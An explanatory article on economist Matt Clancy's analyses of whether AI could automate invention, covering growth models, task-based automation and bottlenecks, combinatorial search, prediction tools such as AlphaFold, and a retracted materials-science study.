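# Matt Clancy on whether AI can automate invention and scientific discovery

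## Clancy's question and the growth theory behind it

Matt Clancy is an economist who reviews academic research on innovation. Since 2022 he has written several times about how the pace of invention, and so economic growth, would change if machines took over some or all of the work of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. He argues that growth would accelerate without limit only if machines could do every essential part of that work, which he thinks is unlikely soon. He starts from standard growth theory and from evidence that a given amount of research effort yields less progress than it used to.

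Clancy holds a doctorate from Iowa State University, where he also taught, and has worked on science policy at the US Department of Agriculture. According to Coefficient Giving's staff page *Matt Clancy*, he joined the philanthropic funder, then called Open Philanthropy, in November 2022 to lead its innovation policy grants. Since March 2025 he has run its Abundance and Growth Fund, first on an interim basis. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) reported that the fund planned to spend at least $120 million over three years.

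Most of his writing on innovation appears in *New Things Under the Sun*, which he calls a living literature review. *What is a Living Literature Review?* (Clancy, 2024) defines the form as an online collection of accessible articles on one research topic, written and updated by a single expert. The author is supposed to explain what researchers concluded and how they reached those conclusions, and to correct articles after publication. In May 2025, for instance, an update in his newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, dealt with what he called "a big retraction".

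His review of whether innovation gets harder dates from June 2021. The essay at the centre of his argument, "What if we could automate invention?", followed in September 2022. In June 2023, he and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu published a debate on AI and explosive growth in the magazine *Asterisk*. His essay on research productivity appeared that year in an OECD volume on AI in science. Two essays from January 2025 cover prediction technologies, tools that help researchers judge which options are worth trying.

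### Why economists tie growth to ideas

An economy can grow for a while by giving each worker more machines, but each further machine adds less than the one before. Ideas don't have this limit because everyone can use the same idea at once. A better seed, for example, raises the harvest on every farm that plants it. Economists therefore generally attribute long-run rises in living standards to technological progress. Clancy does too in an April 2026 post in his newsletter, where he estimates what one slightly better year would be worth to the United States. In his example, income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year, life expectancy also rises a little faster, and then both return to their usual rates. Americans stay about 0.1% richer than they would otherwise have been, and he values the whole gain at roughly $1.2 trillion.

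Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the theory into one line of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, or how many people the budget could hire if it bought nothing else. A $20 million budget when scientists earn $20,000 and an $80 million budget when they earn $80,000 would both pay for 1,000 researchers. Research productivity is growth per effective researcher.

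Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, grew no faster and if anything more slowly. On their measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Many growth models instead treat research productivity as constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year, and that a permanent increase in their number would raise the growth rate permanently.

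### How strong is the evidence that research is getting harder?

Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, in the OECD volume, reviewed this work and the replies to it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind those doublings has grown nearly twentyfold. US corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to 150, their growth rate fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. For basic science, Clancy used Nobel Prizes. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of the awards went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50%.

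Critics dispute whether figures like those for corn show that research is getting harder. Farmers gained as many bushels each year at the end as at the start, so one could say that research was working as well as ever and that nobody should have expected constant percentage growth. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy illustrates this objection with an imaginary cook who invents one recipe a year. The cook's collection grows by 10% a year when it holds ten recipes and by 1% when it holds a hundred, though inventing has become no harder. Clancy replies that growth models already allow for this. They assume that a fixed amount of research *resources* yields a fixed number of innovations, and that those resources improve as the economy does, because researchers get faster computers and better instruments. The models therefore predict that the same number of people, with ever better tools,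 can sustain constant percentage growth, which the data contradict.

Other critics say the studies measure the wrong thing, since chip designers also work on energy use and crop scientists on drought resistance. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it is enough to explain the measured fall in research productivity. For chip research to have stayed as productive as it was in 1970, the share of effort spent on packing transistors more densely would have had to fall from 100% that year to about 5% in 2015. The objection that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so diminishing returns within each kind hardly matter, is harder to answer. Measures that cut across technologies, such as years of life saved per clinical trial or total factor productivity, are evidence against it, but they are noisy. Total factor productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to invention, such as a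 shift in consumer spending towards services.

Clancy concludes that progress at a constant percentage rate has generally taken growing effort, with exceptions that sometimes last decades. He leaves open whether the cause is nature or institutions, for example an ageing scientific workforce or too much attention to citations. The cause matters for automation because machine inventors would face limits set by nature just as people do, but might escape some of the institutional ones.

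### The staircase, with human inventors only

In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked whether automating the production of ideas could cause an economic "singularity", meaning unbounded growth in finite time. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy rebuilt part of their model without equations.

Clancy measures technology by the energy a civilisation can harness, using the Kardashev scale. A Type 1 civilisation captures all the energy from its star that reaches its home planet, a Type 2 civilisation captures everything the star emits, and a Type 3 civilisation captures the output of a whole galaxy. Each type harnesses about ten billion times as much energy as the one below. Clancy divides each gap into ten steps of 0.1, each representing a tenfold increase in energy, and puts humanity today at about 0.7. He uses the scale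 only to avoid calculus, and notes that total factor productivity would work as well.

He then makes some deliberately unrealistic assumptions. Everyone in the world invents full time. The population grows by 0.7% a year, which doubles it every century. Each step up the staircase takes twice as many inventor-years as the last, which represents falling research productivity.

When people do all the inventing, civilisation climbs one step a century. Each step takes twice as much work as the last, but the number of inventors also doubles, so the pace stays constant. Tenfold growth in a century is about 2.3% a year, an ordinary-looking rate. Faster population growth gives faster progress. At 1.4% a year, the population doubles every 50 years and civilisation climbs two steps a century. Progress still does not speed itself up, because the birth rate does not depend on how quickly technology advances.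 If one step in the original case took only 50 years, the population would grow by only about 40% while the work doubled, so the next step would be slower.

If the population stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 100 years, the second 200 and the third 400, so in a thousand years, civilisation climbs three full steps instead of ten. Progress never stops, but the growth rate sinks towards zero. Economists call models like this semi-endogenous, meaning that research drives growth but lasting growth requires a growing supply of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same rule to AI research, where more efficient software takes the place of population growth because it lets the same computers run more automated researchers.

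### The staircase, with machines doing everything

Now suppose that robots do all the inventing, from theory to bringing a product to market. The staircase gets harder to climb at the same rate as before, but a larger economy can now build more inventors. Clancy assumes that the number of robots rises tenfold with each step, in line with energy.

Each step then needs twice as many inventor-years as the last but has ten times as many inventors, so it takes a fifth as long. If the step from 0.6 to 0.7 took a century, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and 0.8 years.

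| Step | Work needed (first step = 1) | People, growing population | People, constant population | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 100 years | 200 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 100 years | 400 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 8 | 100 years | 800 years | 0.8 years |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 16 | 100 years | 1,600 years | 0.16 years |
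| All further steps, without end | | no limit | no limit | 0.04 years |

The times in the machine column add up to a finite total, S. Each step takes one fifth as long as the one before, so the steps after the first add up to S/5. That gives S = 100 + S/5, or S = 125 years. Energy use grows tenfold at each step, and infinitely many steps fit into that time. In the fully automated case, energy use therefore exceeds every finite level within 125 years of the start of the first step, which is within 25 years of civilisation reaching 0.7. This is what "singularity" means here. Ordinary exponential growth also passes any given level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. All the steps beyond 1.0 together take 0.2 years, which is why Clancy finds that a Type 1 civilisation would become a Type 3 civilisation in less than three months.

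These dates are not forecasts, since they follow from the numbers two and ten, which Clancy chose for convenience. Each step lasts as long as the previous one multiplied by the growth in difficulty and divided by the growth in the number of robots, so progress accelerates if the number of robots grows faster than the difficulty. If the number of robots only quadrupled with each step, step lengths would halve (100, 50, 25 years and so on) and sum to 200 years, so the singularity would still come, but later. If the number of robots only doubled, progress would stay at one step a century, and if it grew by less than that, progress would slow down even though robots were doing all the work.

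Full automation is therefore not enough for acceleration, and whether real technologies would meet the condition is an empirical question. The figures from Bloom and colleagues suggest that difficulty grows at different speeds in different fields. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year while density doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. Research productivity in seed yields fell by about 5% a year. At the 1.5% annual growth that Clancy gives for corn in 1980, yields take about 46 years to double, and by then each unit of growth takes about ten times as much effort. Machine inventors could keep up with the rising difficulty far more easily in chips than in seed yields.

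Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in a form that does not depend on steps. They use an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the yearly gain in technology rises when the level of technology rises by 1% and outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, growth speeds up by itself. At exactly 1 growth is steady, and below 1 it slows towards zero. In Clancy's staircase with a constant human population, ten times the technology comes with half the growth rate, so the yearly gain is five times as large and the elasticity is about 0.7. With robots, the growth rate is five times as high, so the yearly gain is fifty times as large and the elasticity is about 1.7.

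Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors. AI research has an additional feedback loop, because better models help write the next generation of algorithms. They roughly calculate that growth in AI research would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, made that research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. AI research is therefore still short of the threshold as of September 2026, though perhaps not by much, and it is only one branch of invention.

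A very large number of machine inventors would matter even if the condition failed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still counts diminishing returns among the main brakes on AI progress, but it estimates that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If Clancy's staircase gets a single thousandfold jump in inventors, with no growth in numbers afterwards, the first step takes about five weeks and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The pace returns to one step a century only after ten steps, which take roughly a hundred years in total. By then energy use has risen ten-billion-fold, though there is no singularity.

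Clancy does not believe that even fully automated invention would fill a galaxy in three months. Nothing travels faster than light, and he estimates that the trip to the galaxy's edge would take close to a million years. (The Milky Way's main disc is nearer 100,000 light-years across, but crossing it would still take far longer than three months.) Unless the robots found a way around that limit, improving at everything else would not get them there sooner. He applies the same reasoning to research, where the obstacle could be any essential task that machines cannot yet do.

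## What happens when machines do only part of the research

In practice, machines do some of the work of research and people do the rest. Aghion and colleagues study this by treating invention as a very long list of tasks. Clancy divides invention into science, engineering and entrepreneurship, then divides science into smaller tasks such as forming hypotheses and collecting data. These can be divided further. A literature review, for example, involves searching, following citations and scanning abstracts. Machines have been taking over tasks on this list for decades. Statistical software replaced calculation by hand, Google replaced walks through library stacks, and the AI system AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

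Clancy assumes that every task is essential, so nobody can skip one or make up for it by doing more of another. He compares invention to a class project in which each student has a different part and the teacher lets nobody leave until everyone is done. The whole class has to wait for the slowest student, however fast the others work.

### One step every 23 years

Clancy then goes back to his staircase with a growing population of human inventors, but now machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year. People do 97.7% of the original tasks after one year and about 10% after a century, and their share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

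Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate as machines approach 90% of the work, because its pace depends only on the tasks that people still do. The labour available for each of those tasks grows by 3% a year, with 0.7% coming from population growth and 2.3% from people moving over from tasks that have been automated. At that rate, it doubles in about 23 years. Each step needs twice as much work on every task as the one before, so civilisation advances one step about every 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

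One step every 23 years or so is more than four times as fast as the one step a century that people manage alone, but the pace is still constant. Clancy leaves out the transition. On his numbers, growth would speed up for a while and then level off. If automation began in a world climbing one step a century, the first step would take about 56 years, the second 32 and the third 27, with later steps settling towards 23.

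Automation can also take the place of population growth. Without automation, the progress of a workforce of constant size would keep slowing. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, that workforce advances one step every 30 years. Even a shrinking workforce can keep making steady progress if automation outpaces its decline.

### The equation behind the example

Aghion and colleagues write the production of new ideas as

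Ȧ = A^φ × [ ∫ X(i)^ρ di ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is the amount added to it each year.
- φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further research. If φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces ever slower percentage growth.
- X(i) is the amount of task i that gets done. The index i runs from 0 to 1, and the integral adds up all the tasks on the list.
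- ρ (rho) measures how well tasks can replace one another. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

Suppose that machines do a share β of the tasks. If K machines and S researchers spread themselves evenly over their own tasks, each automated task gets K/β machines and each remaining task gets S/(1 − β) people. The equation becomes

Ȧ = A^φ × [ β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(S/(1 − β))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

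Clancy's version is the limiting case in which no task can replace another at all. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to zero, and the bracket reduces to the smaller of the two amounts:

Ȧ = A^φ × min[ K/β, S/(1 − β) ]

If machines are plentiful, the smaller amount is S/(1 − β), the number of people per remaining task, which grows by 3% a year in the example. But when automation outpaces the supply of machines, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and building more machines raises output directly, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

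With plentiful machines and an elasticity below 1, long-run growth is

growth rate = [ growth in researchers + automation rate/(1 − σ) ] / (1 − φ)

where the automation rate is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. On Clancy's staircase, ten times the technology means twice the work, which makes 1 − φ about 0.3. With σ at zero, growth is (0.7% + 2.3%)/0.3, or about 10% a year, which is tenfold every 23 years. With σ at 0.5, the automation term doubles and a step takes about 13 years. Clancy's simplification therefore understates the benefit of automation if tasks can partly replace one another, but growth is steady in both cases.

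### The rate of automation matters more than the level

Clancy's main lesson is that the pace of progress depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, and hardly at all on how many they already do. In his model, if automation stopped for good at 97% of tasks, progress would gradually return to one step a century. He thinks this fits the computer age, in which researchers handed one task after another to machines while economic growth stayed steady or slowed. This history is consistent with his model but is weak evidence for it, because research getting harder could also have hidden the gains from automation.

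His other lesson is that complete automation is an exception. The accelerating staircase applies only when machines do 100% of the research, because at 99% the research still has to wait for people to do the rest.

Steady long-run growth can still include a large burst. Clancy notes that an unusually big jump in automation would bring a similarly unusual jump in growth, but he gives no example. The example here uses his numbers but is not his. If machines suddenly take over 90% of the tasks that people still do, and there are enough machines for the job, everyone moves to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Since each step takes twice the work of the last, ten times the labour eventually adds about 3.3 steps (2 to the power 3.3 is roughly 10), or some 77 years of progress at the earlier pace. Much of the gain comes early. The next four steps take about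 3, 6, 9 and 13 years, so energy use rises ten-thousand-fold in 31 years. Later steps lengthen again towards 23 years.

Clancy also treats the rate of automation as given. This assumption matters more than he suggests, because better technology might speed up automation. If the rate doubled with each step, starting from 2.3%, successive steps would take about 23, 19, 12, 7 and 4 years. Growth would keep accelerating even though people still had something to do at every step. His claim that growth cannot keep accelerating before machines do everything holds only if the rate of automation doesn't keep rising.

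Partial automation could also do harm. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which some steps of innovation need human researchers. In that economy, AI helps rivals displace an innovator's product sooner. This makes human research less profitable, so growth could slow or even stop.

### Can more analysis make up for fewer experiments?

Clancy thinks the model's most critical assumption is that tasks are essential. Suppose machines can analyse data without help but only people can run experiments. If scientists could make just as many discoveries with far more analysis and far fewer experiments, machines would not need to learn to run them. They could do more analysis instead, and growth could accelerate as it does under full automation.

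The elasticity of substitution measures how far one task can substitute for another. In the table below, an outcome depends equally on one human task and one machine task, and both start at 1. The human task stays at 1 while the machine task improves.

| Elasticity of substitution | Outcome when the machine task reaches 100 | Outcome when it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Clancy's example) | 1 | 1 |
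| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, even an infinitely good machine produces a limited gain. Aghion and colleagues find that when it is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, because an economy could accumulate more machines and manage without researchers. They regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case, partly because laboratories have been adding machines for a long time and growth has not exploded.

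If the elasticity is exactly 1, a process with no human work produces nothing, so the human tasks are still essential in the everyday sense. Yet Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite in finite time if machines do a large enough share of the tasks. In one of their examples, where machines do half the tasks in both research and ordinary production and φ is 0.5, this happens if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. Clancy's result therefore depends on an elasticity below 1, as he says in a footnote, and not just on every task being necessary.

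He thinks that a large subset of research tasks meets this condition, mostly based on his judgement of what the work involves. Even an artificial general intelligence, or a digital copy of a human brain, would automate only thinking. People would still have to do the physical work and turn discoveries into something useful for as long as machines couldn't. He also suspects that the last few percent of tasks will prove more important and more difficult than they look, so that full automation always seems close but never quite arrives. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from the thinking part of research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

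People do these tasks now, but such examples don't show that machines will remain unable to do them, and Clancy says he isn't sure. Trammell and Korinek note that technology keeps creating new tasks, so a count based on today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. But they add that people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

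### Measuring the bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) turns the same mechanism into something economists could measure field by field. (He and Charles Jones both co-wrote the 2019 chapter.) He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if AI improved. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

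Jones bases his estimate of the strength of bottlenecks on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found an elasticity below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. In the results below, he uses 0.5 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. Where a result depends on the share of tasks machines already do, he assumes it is half.

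| Change | Initial speed of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do | 2.25 times |
| The same, but for only half of those tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks, with no gain in average productivity | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 4 times |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 225 times |

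The second row accounts for the many research machines, such as telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, that better software does not replace. To speed up research tenfold, AI must take over roughly half the tasks that people now do, however good it is at them. If it does 80% of those tasks, machines need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than superhuman skill at a few of them.

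The last row describes a much larger burst of the same kind as the 90% example on Clancy's staircase. Concentrating people on a tenth of their tasks multiplies the pace by 10 if no task can replace another, and by 100 if the elasticity is 0.5. Infinitely productive machines account for the remaining factor of 2.25. These are initial speeds, and the pace falls back if problems get harder as a field advances.

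The 0.5 estimate may not apply to machines, because Ahmadpoor and Jones based it on differences in who worked together, and replacing one colleague with another is quite unlike replacing an experiment with a simulation. As more informal evidence, Jones notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. The same problem may arise across the economy, because it needs progress in many fields and the slow ones hold back overall progress.

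### What past automation suggests about the next few decades

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied the task model to the whole US private business sector. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, not far from the 2.3% that Clancy picked for his illustration. However, these tasks are in ordinary production, not research.

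To separate the effect of the rate of automation from that of its level, they calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports Clancy's first lesson more directly than his own remarks about the computer age, but the figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity of 0.3. At 0.1, it falls to 57%. ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation matter even more. In the main calculation, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

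In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that technological progress speeds up automation, which in turn speeds up progress. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. They also compare a future in which people always keep 3% of the tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. Growth eventually sinks to a low rate if people keep the 3% and explodes if machines do everything, but the two futures are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

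If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, projected growth instead approaches 10% a year by 2040. Projected incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The assumed elasticity also affects whether growth explodes at all. These figures come from Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, which uses an elasticity of 0.3. Their January draft used 0.5, and several other inputs were different too. In their central case, machines take over an ever larger share of tasks, but there is no fixed date by which they can do them all. Growth in that case eventually exploded in the January draft even on the private-business pattern, but in the March draft it speeds up slowly and stays finite. Economists don't know the elasticity precisely enough to choose between the two values.

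Some readers think that even the fast scenario is too slow. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, put growth in the paper's fastest case at 13% by 2040, which suggests that the paper's estimates had changed again. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Historical data cannot settle that disagreement because they only show how fast earlier machines spread.

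## Choosing what to try: combinations of ideas and tools that predict results

Researchers also have to choose which hypothesis to test or which compound to make. Clancy discusses this choice in an essay on combinatorial innovation, the view that people create new ideas by combining existing ones. Thomas Edison, for example, combined thousands of materials with the other parts of his light bulb before he found one that worked as a filament.

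The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n ideas, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. The number of triples rises from 161,700 to about 1.3 million. If combinations can be any size, each new idea doubles the total, and 266 ideas allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

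If growth depended only on this supply, it would explode. Clancy illustrates this using a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman. His example starts with 100 ideas, and one in every hundred untested pairs works and becomes a new idea that can be combined with others. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds, and then the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million to 153 million in a single round. At $1 million a test, the entire US GDP in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, growth depends on research budgets, and it is steady as long as the share of combinations that work doesn't fall.

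In a 2021 model by Charles Jones, the share of combinations that count as progress falls as the best one found so far improves. The quality of each combination is a random draw from a bell curve, and only a draw better than the best so far counts as progress. When the best so far is at the middle of the curve, one draw in two beats it, but when it is five standard deviations above the middle, only about one in 3.5 million does. The best of N draws is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the middle, so quality depends on the logarithm of the number searched. If researchers can search every combination of A ideas, N is 2 to the power A and its logarithm rises in proportion to A. Steady growth in the number of ideas then gives steady growth in quality. But if sorting through combinations takes money or thought, N can grow no faster than those resources do, and progress slows.

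AI could raise N, but the logarithm limits the gain. On Jones's bell curve, searching 3.5 billion combinations instead of 3.5 million raises the best result only from about 5 to about 6.2. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, whose model Clancy also reviews, argue that there will eventually be more combinations than any AI can search, so the acceleration from AI must end. In their model, AI also gives researchers access to more existing knowledge, and that benefit lasts. Growth could speed up if outstanding combinations were common and search kept pace with the growing number of combinations, but Clancy doubts this will happen because innovation seems to be getting harder.

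### Looking where the light is

Maps, gene studies and ordinary software also help researchers decide where to look, and economists have had longer to measure their effects. Clancy reviews this evidence in *Prediction Technologies and Innovation*. The worry is that researchers will search where these tools make it easy, even if better discoveries lie elsewhere. This is called the streetlight effect, after the drunk who drops his keys in a field but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

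Hoelzemann and colleagues (2024) showed that better information can do harm by leading people to try the same thing. Researchers learn from each other's successes and failures, so a group does better when its members try different things, but individuals have little reason to care what others learn from them. In the experiment, participants chose among five options with unknown payoffs, then chose again after learning of any high payoff that someone had found. Without hints, they spread out, which helped the group find the best option. When the experimenters revealed which option had a middling payoff, many people took it, and the group found the best one less often. Clancy reports that participants were usually worse off with this information than with none.

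A made-up example shows why sensible people would do this. Five people face five boxes. One box pays $10 to anyone who opens it, one pays $6 and three pay nothing. If nobody knows what any box pays and each person opens a different one, they average $3.20 in the first round and all take the $10 in the second, for a total of $13.20. If everyone knows which box pays $6, each person can earn $12 by opening it twice. Someone who alone tried an unknown box first would expect $2.50 in that round and $7 in the second, for a total of $9.50. So everyone opens the $6 box twice and earns $1.20 less than they would have averaged knowing nothing.

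Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on more than 4,000 diseases. When early papers found a medium-strength link between a disease and a gene, later papers examined fewer new genes. Researchers typically found a strong link two years sooner for diseases that had only a weak early link. The diseases may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

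Kim (2023) studied Phaser, a program released in 2003 that helps biologists work out a protein's structure if they already know the structure of a close relative. She sorted proteins into clusters with similar sequences. After its release, the number of solved structures rose by 7% in clusters where biologists already knew a structure, relative to clusters where they didn't. The clusters with a known structure also had a larger rise in structures that never appeared in a journal and that no patent cited, which Kim takes as a sign of less important work.

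Gene maps can draw research toward genes that have no real link to a disease. Tranchero (2023) looked at 1,259 studies that searched for genes linked to diseases, and about 85% of the links failed to replicate. A false link still raised the number of related patent applications by 0.07 to 0.15 a year, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for a true one. Because false links are much more common, these figures imply that roughly half of the extra applications followed false links. But mapping can also help research succeed. Kao (2023) studied 168 cancer-mapping projects and found that clinical trials begun after a map revealed a link were somewhat more likely to succeed.

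Clancy notes that none of these studies of real tools measures herding directly. He also thinks any discovery can cause herding by making one line of research look better than the rest. One remedy is to reward exploration, for example by giving extra credit to whoever finds something first. Another is to build tools with much wider coverage, which he compares to floodlights.

### Who gains, novices or experts?

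In *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?*, Clancy treats an invention as a set of sub-problems. Experts are good at the sub-problems in their own field, while novices aren't good at any. A tool that solves the sub-problems experts are already good at lets novices catch up. If the tool instead solves sub-problems outside the experts' field, experts can gain more than novices, because they can combine its answers with skills novices lack.

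Suppose an invention requires solving two problems, A and B. A novice has a 20% chance of solving each, while an expert has an 80% chance with A and 20% with B. The novice succeeds 4% of the time and the expert 16%. A tool that raises everyone's chance with A to 80% brings the novice up to 16% and leaves the expert at 16%. If it raises everyone's chance with B to 80% instead, the novice again reaches 16%, but the expert reaches 64%. These numbers are not Clancy's, but they follow his rule. The rule is connected to essential tasks because a tool for one task is most useful to people who can already do the others.

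From 1972, images from the Landsat satellites helped mining companies spot geological signs of gold. Clouds spoiled some images more or less at random, so Nagaraj (2022) could compare land with and without a good picture. Established firms found more gold on land with a good picture, whatever the local regulatory and institutional barriers. New firms also found more, and their share of discoveries rose, where those barriers were low or moderate. The images did not help new firms where the barriers were high, presumably because these firms lacked experience of dealing with officials and local rules.

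Drug research fits the rule too. Tranchero found that firms whose scientists had published on a gene filed more patents after true links but not after false ones. Their expertise helped them judge which links on the map were true, which they could not learn from the map itself. In Kao's data, firms that probably had private cancer maps responded only about 40% as strongly to public ones as other firms did. Clancy expects AI to keep getting better at finding patterns in data, so he thinks it could erode the advantage of experts who mainly do that, including people who write literature reviews, as he does. Experts whose knowledge is unwritten, or who must test what the AI suggests, may gain more than novices.

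### The retracted study of AI in materials science

Both essays originally relied on one study of modern AI, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that was later retracted. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT concluded that the paper should no longer be part of public discussion. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy, 2025) reports that the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor said they had "no confidence" in the paper's data or in the truth of the research.

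The paper described a large, unnamed materials company that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen research teams. Those teams supposedly discovered 20–50% more new materials, and more unusual ones. The most productive 30% of scientists gained 60–80%, while the least productive 30% gained little or nothing. People who were good at evaluating ideas benefited about four times as much as those who were good at generating them.

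These results suited Clancy's argument, and he had used them as his example of a floodlight and as his clearest case of a tool that helps experts more than novices. In his essay on automating invention, he also used them to show researchers moving to tasks that machines hadn't taken over. After MIT's announcement, he removed the paper from all three articles. He apologised for having promoted it and admitted that the data had struck him as almost too good to be true. He decided not to adopt stricter checks himself because he publishes quickly and expects to revise, but he thinks economists should routinely replicate influential papers.

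Removing the paper left Clancy with no evidence that AI increases the number or novelty of discoveries, or that it favours experts. The removal does not affect the model of automation or the studies of older tools. Clancy noted that without this one counterexample, all the evidence left in his essay on prediction and innovation pointed towards narrower research. He expected new studies of AI soon.

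### What happened after AlphaFold

Economists got a better test in July 2021, when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predictions for about 365,000 protein structures. A year later, the company had published more than 200 million. Solving a single structure in the laboratory can take years and cost $100,000 or more, so one might have expected biologists to solve far fewer that way after the release.

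Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that researchers kept adding experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, at about the same rate as before AlphaFold. Many now use AlphaFold's predictions in those experiments. Phaser's method used to need the known structure of a closely related protein, but a prediction can now take its place. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied the starting point for more than half of the structures that researchers solved this way without a close relative's structure.

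Experiments still provide information that predictions lack. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10% of the protein building blocks AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may simply want to keep doing the work they know best.

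AlphaFold seems to have changed what biologists study. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Excluding papers that report structures, research on the first group rose by 16–25% relative to the second, and by 35–40% by 2024. This relative change shows attention shifting towards neglected proteins, but it doesn't establish that biologists produced more research overall.

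*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) found that AlphaFold led the biologists who solve protein structures to do more work on familiar proteins. The study compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence. For a protein predicted confidently throughout, AlphaFold raised the number of new experimental structures by 41%. The increase came from proteins that already had a structure, which researchers often studied again to see them in a new shape or attached to another molecule. First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common, and those that researchers did solve tended to be closer to known ones. Mohnen and Gans worry that, in the long run, AI systems trained on these experiments may get richer data about familiar proteins and less about unfamiliar ones.

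The 41% increase is compatible with the steady total that Hill and Stein found. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and laboratories could create that gap by shifting work from one group to the other without doing more in total. The two studies can also both be right about the direction of research, since biologists who use structures may be moving into less familiar areas while those who solve them stay close to what they know.

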